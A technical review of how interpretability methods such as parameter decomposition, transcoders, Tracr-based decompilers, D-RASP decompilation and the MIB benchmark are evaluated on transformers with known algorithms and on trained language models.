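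SPD split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as APD had. APD also split the output weights into 100 components, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents there that are almost always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as one large mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer was right. They now favour SPD's because it reproduces the original computation more cleanly, and they attribute APD's to a poorly chosen setting. But SPD's answer also depends on a setting. If the penalty on importance is too strong, SPD also splits the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per function, although it then reproduces the outputs badly. The network came from ordinary training, so there was no planted answer to check against, and they used the method under test to help decide what the correct answer was.

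Braun and colleagues also ran APD on a network whose hand-written weights compute a gated trigonometric function. This is closer to a model with a known algorithm, but it is a single example and not a transformer.

### Grouping the small pieces

Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that needs several directions or layers has to be assembled afterwards. The idea is to group subcomponents that tend to be active on the same inputs. In the example above, the 50 subcomponents of the outgoing weights would form one group. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents by inspection because they thought the right groups were obvious in their test networks. Their excellent scores therefore apply only to the individual subcomponents and don't test any automatic method of grouping them.

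*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scales the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a successor method called VPD. VPD searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it, whereas the earlier method shrank unimportant subcomponents at random. VPD also includes a grouping method, which looks for clusters that give a short overall description of how the network uses its subcomponents. The researchers rarely used the grouping method because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. They also could not have checked the groups against a known answer, because the model was naturally trained.

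They found that subcomponents in attention layers typically span several heads. If this is common, methods that treat whole heads as units will often divide the network in the wrong places. InterpBench couldn't reveal such an error, because its labels also refer to whole heads.

Parameter decomposition has had less testing on transformers with known algorithms. Bushnaq and colleagues mention earlier work that found induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) compares APD and SPD with another variant, which reconstructs each example's gradients instead of the weights.

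Compiled programs could be a difficult case for these methods, which can separate two mechanisms only if the network uses them on different inputs. On every list, the sorting program computes `target_pos` and then moves the numbers, so a grouping based on which pieces are active together would probably merge these two steps. It might also split `target_pos` by value, since different parts of the MLP handle counts of 1 and 2. Language models perform many tasks and are more likely to use different mechanisms on different inputs, so a failure on the sorting program wouldn't necessarily predict a failure on them.

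### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder only describes a network's activity, using a large learned dictionary of rarely active features. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it must also approximate the layer's computation.

To compare the two, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but lets only the eight most active through at each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron, the kind of structure both methods are supposed to find. The model's algorithm is still unknown, though, because the model was neither compiled from a given algorithm nor trained to follow one.

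Korznikov and colleagues trained the transcoder and the autoencoder on the middle layer, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They then found the learned feature closest to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also did better with other sparsity settings and other variants of the two methods.

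The test suits the transcoder unusually well because the transcoder and the layer both multiply their input by a matrix, keep the eight largest results, and multiply by a second matrix. The transcoder could in principle have copied the layer almost exactly, but its features matched the true vectors only moderately well. In an ordinary language model, such a close copy may not exist.

The test also doesn't measure grouping. Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits in the model. For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat". The researchers sorted these neurons into ones that respond to particular words, ones that represent concepts such as hunger, and ones that promote the output. These groups are plausible, but they come from human judgement, as groupings in other language models do.

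One feature-dictionary study, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), tested a circuit discovery method on transformers compiled from four Tracr programs: reversing a list, `frac_prevs`, sorting, and sorting by frequency. The method scores the query, key and value parts of each attention head by the number of distinct features they use. It achieved an AUROC of 1.0 on all four programs.

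This result is weaker than it sounds. The study counts a part as belonging to the circuit if it makes a non-trivial contribution to the residual stream, and idle heads in a Tracr model write zeros on every input. The method therefore only had to distinguish parts whose activity varies from parts whose activity never does. The study also tested only whether the method selects the right parts, not whether it groups them correctly.

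### The missing test

No published study appears to score a grouping method on Tracr or InterpBench models. Such a study could use the public models and take the compiler's graph as its reference grouping, but researchers would need to choose the programs carefully.

Many programs have nothing to group. In `frac_prevs`, each variable has one component, so a method gets the right answer by leaving every component separate. The adjusted Rand index doesn't work here either, because it is 0 for every grouping that merges components and undefined (0/0) for the correct one. A useful test needs programs like `sort_unique`, where two components produce one variable, and programs like `pair_balance`, where one MLP layer computes two variables.

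The test also needs simple rules as baselines. In the sorting network, the rule "put each attention layer with the MLP layer after it" gives the correct group for `target_pos` without examining any weights. The same rule fails on `pair_balance`, where attention layer 2 computes the two fractions and MLP layer 2 subtracts one from the other. If a method can't beat this rule across a varied set of programs, its successes on individual programs are little evidence that it can recover variables.

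The tester would withhold the program and the number of variables, and give the method only the weights, some inputs and the resulting activity. Three measurements would then show where it succeeds or fails:

- whether it leaves out the idle components;
- how well its groups of working components match the compiler's, corrected for chance;
- whether swapping a group's value in from another input has the effect that the proposed variable predicts.

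The third measurement would detect when a correct group has the wrong label. It would also give a good score to groupings that differ from the compiler's but describe the network equally well.

Running the same program in several kinds of network would help explain failures. A method might succeed on the compiled version but fail once compression has mixed the directions, which would suggest that it relies on each variable having its own coordinates. With strict interchange intervention training, the tester could train the same program into networks that start from different random weights and check whether the method finds the same groups in each. The tester should also run the method on networks whose weights have been randomly reset, to see how readily it finds groups where there is no algorithm.

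A transformer computes `target_pos` separately at every token position, so a method that works on individual activity values may return one variable per position. The tester has to decide whether to count these as one variable or several, and neither choice is obviously right. Treating each position separately would also multiply the number of parts for UCAD. Saulus and colleagues have tested it on at most 128 parts, so tests of UCAD might have to start with very short lists. Size should be less of an obstacle for parameter decomposition, because the largest network in TracrBench has 2.7 million parameters, about 4% of the size of the language model that VPD has already decomposed.

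## Can the program itself be read back from the weights?

A recovered program has to contain the right variables, the order in which the network computes them, and the operations that turn one into the next. Recovering a program is harder than finding groups or an alignment, but anyone can check the result by running it and comparing its outputs with the network's. Some researchers train a second network to translate weights into code. Others rewrite the network as a very long program and then shorten it.

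### Training a network to reverse the compiler

A meta-model is a model trained to interpret another model. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* counts linear probes as the simplest kind, but a meta-model can also take a network's weights as input and output code. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues used meta-models to detect trojans (hidden triggers that make a network misbehave) in image models and to generate RASP code from Tracr weights. Baker (2023) also set out to map weights to code in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis that Langosco co-supervised. *Meta-Models* (2024) extends the idea to the activations of language models, fine-tuning a meta-model on tasks such as detecting emotions and then testing whether it can also detect lying.

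Training a decompiler requires many pairs of weights and known programs, which Tracr can produce automatically. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 pairs. Their program generator starts with a pool that contains only `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly picks one of five RASP functions, takes its inputs from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. Later, it also removes variables from the pool after using them, so the program converges on a single output. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or quickly. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines.

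The decompiler is a transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. It reads a compiled network as a sequence of 8 to 42 weight matrices, each flattened into a vector and labelled with its shape, role and place in the network. It then writes the program with four tokens per line, one for the function and three for its inputs.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two modes. It predicted each token from the true program up to that point in one mode, and from its own earlier output in the other.

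| Recovered programs | Shown the true program so far | Shown its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compile without error | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports over 30% exact reproductions and over 70% equivalent programs, but these figures come from different modes. The other columns depend on showing the true program, which a user wouldn't have, so only the last column measures decompilation.

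Showing the decompiler the true program makes its results worse on two of the three measures. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that the decompiler does better when it can build on its own earlier output. Suppose a program has two lines, A and B, that can come in either order, and the decompiler writes B first. If it is then given A as the true first line, it writes B again, so its output has two copies of B and no A.

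### Equivalent but not identical

Many different programs can compute the same function. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had code identical to another's. A decompiler can easily write an equivalent program that differs from the original.

In one of the paper's examples, the original and recovered programs differ in only one operation. One program takes the absolute value of a number, and the other replaces negative numbers with 0. The number is a `selector_width`, which is never negative, so the two operations always give the same result. Tracr builds its lookup tables only from the values a variable can take, so both programs should compile to the same weights. No decompiler could determine which one the programmer wrote, so it would be unfair to count this program as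 a failure.

But equivalent outputs don't show that the decompiler recovered the right variables, since a program that sorts by counting tokens would pass as `sort_unique`. A better test would compile the recovered program and compare its weights with the original's. If they are identical, the decompiler has recovered everything about the program that the weights determine. A user could run this check without knowing the true program. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report such a comparison, so the share of programs with the right variables could be anywhere between 26% and 73%.

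Some of the exact reproductions may also be recall of training examples. Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test programs separately, but they don't mention removing any that also occur in the training data. If 5% of programs have a copy in a sample of 10,000, a larger share probably have one in a set 53 times as large.

Compiled weights also make decompiling much easier than trained weights would. Tracr compiles a given program into the same weights every time, and an operation leaves a similar pattern wherever it occurs, which the decompiler can learn to recognise. A trained network's residual stream has no natural axes, so the same program could appear as many different sets of matrices, and a decompiler would have to recognise them all.

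Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights are dense and unstructured compared with Tracr's compiled weights. They also note that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and that even its short programs can take a person some minutes to understand. They suggest adapting it to compressed Tracr models as a step towards decompiling trained weights.

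### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, derive a program directly from the weights of an ordinary small transformer with GPT-2's architecture, without training a decompiler. The program is in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect in which a selector holds numerical scores instead of true/false values. `aggregate` passes these scores through a softmax and averages over the current and earlier positions, as an attention head in GPT-2 does. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

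The method first rewrites the whole transformer. Let $t_i$ be the one-hot code of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ the one-hot code of the position itself. At the input, the residual stream is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. A first-layer head computes how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ as

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\, (E t_j + P p_j),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes one `select`. The matrix for the first term, $E^\top Q^\top K E$, has a row and a column for every token, so each entry shows how strongly one particular token attends to another. Rotating the residual stream would change $E$, $Q$ and $K$ but not their product. The method therefore avoids the problem that the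 stream has no natural axes.

Later layers work the same way, except that there are more variables, one for each path that information can take through the network. Layer normalisation gets in the way because it rescales each vector by a different factor. Huang and colleagues replace it with a linear operation:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta,$$

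where $\gamma'$ is the same for every input. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, some D-RASP program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

However, that program can be very long. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because every head makes a new version of every existing variable, and the old and new variables can then all pass through the MLP as well. The program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model.

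The next step removes most of these lines. As in Edge Pruning, gradient descent determines which connections to cut, and a learned constant replaces whatever a cut connection carried. The method prunes whole components first, then paths, and then individual `select` terms, so it never has to write out the full program. It also tries to split each MLP into several smaller ones that each take a single input. The main measure of success is match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same predictions as the original model at every position that counts. Huang and colleagues consider a model decompiled if its match accuracy is at least 90%, and keep the shortest program that qualifies.

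Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with named primitives from a library. For example, the attention primitive `k == q` attends wherever the key equals the query, and the MLP primitive "harden" sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0. The method could replace only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. For the rest, a person has to look at how inputs map to outputs.

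### A program for copying a list

Huang and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to copy lists in which no number occurs twice. For the list 7, 3, 9, it reads BOS 7 3 9 SEP and has to continue with 7 3 9 EOS, where SEP separates the list from the copy and EOS marks the end. Leaving out the special cases, the extracted program amounts to:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
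a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

The first two lines store the previous token at each position. The next two look for an earlier position whose previous token matches the current token, and retrieve the token there.

| Current token | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
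| `a1` (previous token) | – | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 3 |
| Prediction | – | – | – | – | 7 | 3 | 9 | EOS |

When the model has just written 7, the program finds the 3 in the original list, because the token before it is 7, and predicts 3. A special rule retrieves the first number at SEP. No number follows the final 9 in the original list, so the bias towards EOS ends the copy. This is the induction head algorithm, which other researchers had already proposed for the task.

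The program's 94% match accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model works this way, because the model copies almost perfectly and any other correct copying program would match it about as well. The stronger evidence is that the program came from the model's weights. Before the primitives are added, each remaining line uses a matrix calculated from particular heads. The same patterns were visible when Huang and colleagues simplified these matrices without primitives. One matrix links each position to the previous one, and another links each token to itself.

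A model trained to sort shows why a method should also be able to find algorithms that nobody built into the model. In the extracted program, each number attends most to the smallest number larger than itself. After the model writes 2 from the list 4, 2, 7, it attends most to the 4. An MLP then turns the result into a single choice, and the model writes 4 next. The program has no counterpart to `target_pos` because a model that writes its output one token at a time doesn't have to compute a number's final position. Neither the attention matrix nor the MLP matched a primitive, so the researchers inspected both to work out what they do.

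### Which models the method decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. If so, the models that generalise should be the ones that can be decompiled. The table counts a task as generalising if at least one model trained on it did.

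| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Did not generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

In the formal-language tasks, the model has to give every token that could come next, for example in a string of balanced brackets. The three algorithmic tasks on which the model did not generalise were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

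The extracted programs are usually short. The one for finding the most frequent letter has three lines, whether it comes from the 56-line program or the 16-million-line one. One of the longer programs, for brackets nested up to 12 deep, has 14 lines. Match accuracy averaged 95% after all the steps. But the 90% threshold applies before primitives replace the learned operations, and two of the 22 published programs end up below it, at 80% and 86%.

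The programs also vary less than the circuits they come from. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on the most-frequent-letter task, changing only the random seed. Pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten models gave the same program. A program doesn't record which head or layer carries out a step, so different circuits with the same mechanism can give the same program. But for copying strings in which no pair of adjacent symbols repeats, seven decompiled models gave four different programs.

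Repeating the training also weakened the link between generalisation and successful decompilation. On that paired copying task, all ten models generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten models generalised, yet two could be decompiled.

### Does failure mean that there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues argue that the method fails on non-generalising models because such models probably rely on heuristics for which no short program exists, so there is nothing to extract. They concede that the method could also miss a short program that a model does contain, for example if layer normalisation can't be linearised, but they think this is uncommon.

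Two results give their reading some support. They took the models that had failed linearisation and pruned them again with the original layer normalisation in place, and most of the circuits stayed dense. Also, one of the five languages on which a generalising model couldn't be decompiled is known to be inexpressible in C-RASP, the dialect most closely linked to length generalisation.

Other results are harder to explain in this way. The method decompiled models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not 3, although the model for depth 3 was perfectly accurate at every length. The program for depth 4 has only four lines. It works out the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS so far, and allows another opening bracket if

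$$\#\text{open} - \#\text{close} < 4 \cdot \#\text{BOS}.$$

Changing the 4 to a 3 gives a program for depth 3. The model may solve the task differently, but a short solution exists. Another of the five languages forbids three zeros in a row, which a program can check by looking at the last two symbols.

Six models were nearly perfect up to length 50, the longest in training, but did poorly beyond it. When the program had to match them only up to length 50, three of the six could be decompiled. A short program evidently describes those three on the inputs they handle well, even though they don't generalise. Huang and colleagues note that such a program can't explain the errors on longer inputs. For the other three, linearising layer normalisation still reduced match accuracy to almost zero.

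The primitives did not cause the failures, because they are introduced only after pruning, and an operation that matches none of them stays in the program for a person to interpret. All five failures on generalising languages happened earlier, when the researchers linearised layer normalisation. A failure at that stage shows that the model depends on rescaling its activity differently for different inputs. A model could do this while following a short program, so the researchers' interpretation of the failures seems plausible for many of the non-generalising models but unproven for any particular one. A successful decompilation is much better evidence, because it produces a program that others can test.

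### Testing decompilers on planted programs

Models with known algorithms could help separate the two explanations. We know these models contain a short program, so any failure to recover it must come from the method. Huang and colleagues report no such test. They contrast their method with earlier decompilers, which work on Tracr models, and apply it only to models trained in the standard way.

Ordinary Tracr models and the InterpBench models based on them wouldn't settle the question, because they have no layer normalisation and so would skip the step where the doubtful failures happened. A better test would use strict interchange intervention training to plant the bracket program for depth 3 in a transformer with layer normalisation. If the method still failed, its failure on the naturally trained model would be little evidence that no short program exists there. If it succeeded on many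 planted programs, the paper's interpretation of that failure would become more credible.

A tester scoring the extracted programs would also have to allow for the order in which the method tries primitives. In `frac_prevs`, the first MLP layer computes `is_x` from the one-hot code of the token. Any function of a one-hot code is linear, since a matrix can list the output for each token. For an MLP, the method first tries the primitive "leave the input unchanged", which would fit perfectly here because a later matrix could do the lookup. The extracted program would probably average the tokens first and then read off the share of "x", so it would be correct even though `is_x` was missing.

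The tester should also build networks that use different algorithms for the same task. One network could sort by counting tokens and another by computing `target_pos`, with both algorithms written so that each position reads only earlier ones, as D-RASP requires. If a method returned the same program for both networks, that program would describe the task rather than the network, and match accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

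The natural next step would be to test the neural decompiler on networks that run RASP programs but have less regular weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* already translates Tracr models into transformers with weights more like those that gradient descent produces. A few hundred of these transformers would be enough to test a decompiler, but training a decompiler would take far more. Training 533,000 networks would take about 60 years on a single graphics card at one hour each, the shortest typical training time for an InterpBench model.

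## How far do these results carry over to trained language models?

Researchers who test a method on a model with a known algorithm usually want to apply it to a language model afterwards. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a fully featured language model, so they treat tests on compiled models as a minimum bar: a good method has to pass them, but passing doesn't validate it. Gupta and colleagues go further. They call InterpBench a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. (The name is confusing, because the argument treats InterpBench as an easy case.)

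### What passing and failing imply

Gupta and colleagues concede that success may not carry over, because their models are very small and each runs only one algorithm. Their model for the name task has a 64-dimensional residual stream and a sixth as many attention heads as GPT-2 small. The single task may matter more than the size, because a method then only has to separate the parts that do something from the parts that do nothing. Nearly every part of a language model does something, so the method has to find the parts that serve one particular task.

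A method's failure on these transformers seems to be a safer guide to language models than its success, but the failure carries over only if its cause also occurs in language models. For example, in a compiled model, ACDC removed the edges that carry token positions, because positions are the same on every input. Positions are also the same across equally long prompts in a language model, so this failure would probably carry over. InterpBench's models have very small gradients, which could make a gradient-based method fail. If those gradients come from training the networks until every swap succeeds, the same method could still work well on a language model.

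Gupta and colleagues made this kind of exception for sparse autoencoders, which they did not test because their models have so few features. So when a method fails, we need to know why before counting the failure against it.

### How realistic are InterpBench's models?

The inference from failure would be stronger if InterpBench's networks resembled trained ones, and Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they do. First, they compared histograms of the weights in one MLP matrix, using networks that compute `frac_prevs`, and measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

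For the second, they ran ACDC at a range of thresholds on compiled, SIIT-trained and naturally trained networks for the same task. At each threshold, they replaced the output of every node ACDC had rejected with that node's average output and measured the network's accuracy. They then calculated how closely each network's accuracies tracked those of the naturally trained one. The table gives this measure averaged over five tasks.

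| Network | Divergence from natural weights | Correlation with natural accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT, without the strictness loss | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are much closer to natural networks than Tracr networks are on both measures. Their accuracies also tracked those of natural networks more closely on a larger set of 11 tasks.

But plain IIT scores slightly better still, even though IIT networks don't implement the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between IIT and SIIT too small to support any substantial claim. Even so, IIT's scores show that a network can look realistic by these measures when its circuit label is wrong.

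Both measures also miss large differences between networks. Shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix would destroy whatever it computes without changing its histogram. The correlation ignores how high the accuracies are. If one network's accuracy at four thresholds is 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another's is 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their correlation is 0.996, although the second network does much worse at every threshold. Accuracy generally falls as ACDC rejects more nodes, so some correlation is almost guaranteed.

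For the second comparison, Gupta and colleagues also trained new SIIT and natural networks instead of using the published ones, which have extra heads. They matched the architecture to the compiled model's to avoid errors from having different numbers of edges.

The biggest omission is that neither measure compares InterpBench with a language model. A "natural" model here is a small network trained on the same toy task.

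Gupta and colleagues report one such comparison, made for a different purpose. They swapped single nodes in GPT-2 small on 10,000 examples of the name task and counted how often the answer changed. Swapping a node in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it. Some nodes outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. In InterpBench's model for the same task, swapping the median circuit node changed 99% of answers, and swapping any node outside the circuit changed at most 0.1%.

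Part of this difference may come from errors in the GPT-2 circuit, which people identified by hand. The figures also leave out the first MLP layer. The original study had not examined this layer, which changed 99.9% of answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit is more spread out or more redundant. If so, InterpBench lacks a difficulty that matters a great deal for grouping, because a method that judges heads one at a time may miss a whole group of heads that can substitute for one another.

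### The same methods on both kinds of model

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that applies the same methods to a known circuit and to language models. Its circuit localization track tests whether a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. Its causal variable localization track tests whether a method finds the features that carry a given variable. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

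Nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, so the first track measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer that fits the corrupted input. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\emptyset$ is the network with everything corrupted. If the gap is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, then $f = 0.8$. A method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between its faithfulness curve and a perfect score:

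$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk,$$

where $C_k$ contains a share $k$ of the edges. Lower is better. A companion score rewards only components that help the model give the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues also trained an InterpBench-style transformer with a known circuit for the name task, and they report edge AUROC for it (higher is better). The table compares these scores with CMD on the same task in the four language models. A dash means that no result was published for that combination. Exact patching and mask learning would have needed too much time or memory on the larger models.

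| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, CMD | Gemma 2 2B, CMD | Llama 3.1 8B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
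| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Node-level attribution, averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Node-level attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |

The three versions of EAP differ in what they replace an edge's value with. The two versions of EAP-IG average gradients along different paths, one moving the model's input towards the corrupted input and the other moving the internal activations. Exact edge patching measures the effect of every edge by replacing its value, while EAP only approximates that effect. Information flow routes doesn't intervene on the model, and selects an edge when the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next.

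Information flow routes ties with the inputs version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, but its success doesn't carry over to Llama. There its CMD is 0.83, worse than that of random scores, while EAP-IG's is 0.01. Someone who compared the two methods only on the known circuit would have had no reason to prefer EAP-IG, the one that works in language models.

A method can fail on a known circuit and still do well on a trained language model. Exact edge patching does worse than random scores on the known circuit but has the best CMD of any method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may suffer from the smaller number of examples they could run, and from testing each edge separately. But too few examples would make the ranking noisier, and a purely noisy ranking should score about 0.5, whereas exact edge patching scores 0.28. Reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.72, almost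 the same as EAP's 0.73 with corrupted values. The method may therefore be finding many of the right edges but giving their effects the wrong sign.

Some results carry over. Node-level methods do badly on both kinds of model, partly because selecting a node brings in all its outgoing edges. The activations version of EAP-IG beats EAP with corrupted values on the known circuit, and it does at least as well on the name task in every language model. But it does much worse than EAP on the science questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.30 against 0.11 on the easier set.

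### How well do the rankings agree?

The rank correlations below show how similarly the methods rank on different models. A correlation is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on two models and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlations are calculated from the published scores for the name task, excluding the random baseline. Only GPT-2 and Qwen have results for all ten methods.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge patching |
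|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Known circuit and Qwen | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Exact edge patching strongly affects the correlations because its rank changes so much. Without it, the method rankings on the two language models correlate closely with each other, but the ranking on the known circuit correlates only moderately with either. These correlations are rough because there are so few methods and several scores are tied.

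The disagreement is partly due to the scores, which measure different things. AUROC measures how well a method finds the planted edges, and CMD measures how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues' results for edge-level subnetwork probing and GCL show that this difference matters even within known-circuit models.

CMD also depends mostly on large circuits, since half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.07 by the same calculation, which would be a fairly good score in the table. But the known circuits in Tan and colleagues' test had a median of 5.7% of the edges, so a method could score well on CMD without finding anything useful at that size.

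The effect of the replacement value also differed. With average values instead of corrupted ones, EAP did slightly better on the known circuit but much worse on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted values to do well on the language models because the evaluation there also uses them. AUROC, the score used on the known circuit, does not have this bias. Researchers could calculate CMD on the known circuit as well, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the score.

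The comparison also uses only one known circuit. It leaves out ACDC, the strongest method in Gupta and colleagues' evaluation, so we can't tell whether ACDC's lead on InterpBench would carry over to this circuit.

### Locating variables in language models

For the second track, Mueller and colleagues proposed an algorithm for each task and tested where its variables are in the model. They compared DAS with methods that learn a mask over ready-made features (single neurons, principal components, or sparse autoencoder features) to make swaps succeed. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table gives IIA in percent at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

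| Method | Position of the right answer (colour questions) | Continent of a city | Carry in two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 83 | 65 |
| Mask over neurons | 73 | 80 | 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 74 | 74 | 56 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 65 | 72 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 62 | 45 |

DAS did best overall, which isn't surprising, because it's the only method that learns its features from the proposed algorithm. More strikingly, the autoencoder features generally did no better than neurons.

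This track has no model with a known algorithm, so its low scores are hard to interpret. Every method was at chance on the carry variable in Gemma, and the methods found only faint signs of it in Llama. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. They hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. However, Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map on the same Llama model and found a feature that passed a carry test but was probably a parasite feature. A method might therefore score higher on this benchmark by finding a false variable.

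In the name task, Wang and colleagues put four GPT-2 heads in one class because they all steer attention away from the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues looked for two variables in these heads, the repeated name's position and its identity. The best assignment of whole heads gave position to three heads and identity to the fourth. Using features within the heads instead lowered the squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. A class based on what heads do can therefore be too coarse to separate the variables they carry, and even whole heads may be too coarse.

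### Algorithms predicted by theory

Another way to connect the two kinds of model is to choose an algorithm that a transformer can run in theory, train a transformer on the task in the ordinary way, and check whether it uses that algorithm. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) does this for adding 1 to a binary number. The algorithm comes from B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false.

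For input bits $b_1 \dots b_n$, with the most significant bit first, the algorithm computes three variables at each output position $k$:

$$B_k = b_k, \qquad C_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad Y_k = B_k \oplus C_k.$$

$B_k$ copies the input bit. $C_k$ is the carry, which is 1 if all the lower bits are 1 and is always 1 at the last position. $Y_k$ flips the bit if there is a carry. For 1011, the carries are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the output is 1100.

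Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with layer normalisation only on this task. The networks first memorised their training examples and much later began to handle new numbers perfectly. The researchers then used DAS to look for each variable along a single direction at four places. The table gives the average IIA over five networks for 16-bit numbers.

| Place | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
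|---|---|---|---|
| After attention layer 1 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After MLP layer 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After attention layer 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After MLP layer 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

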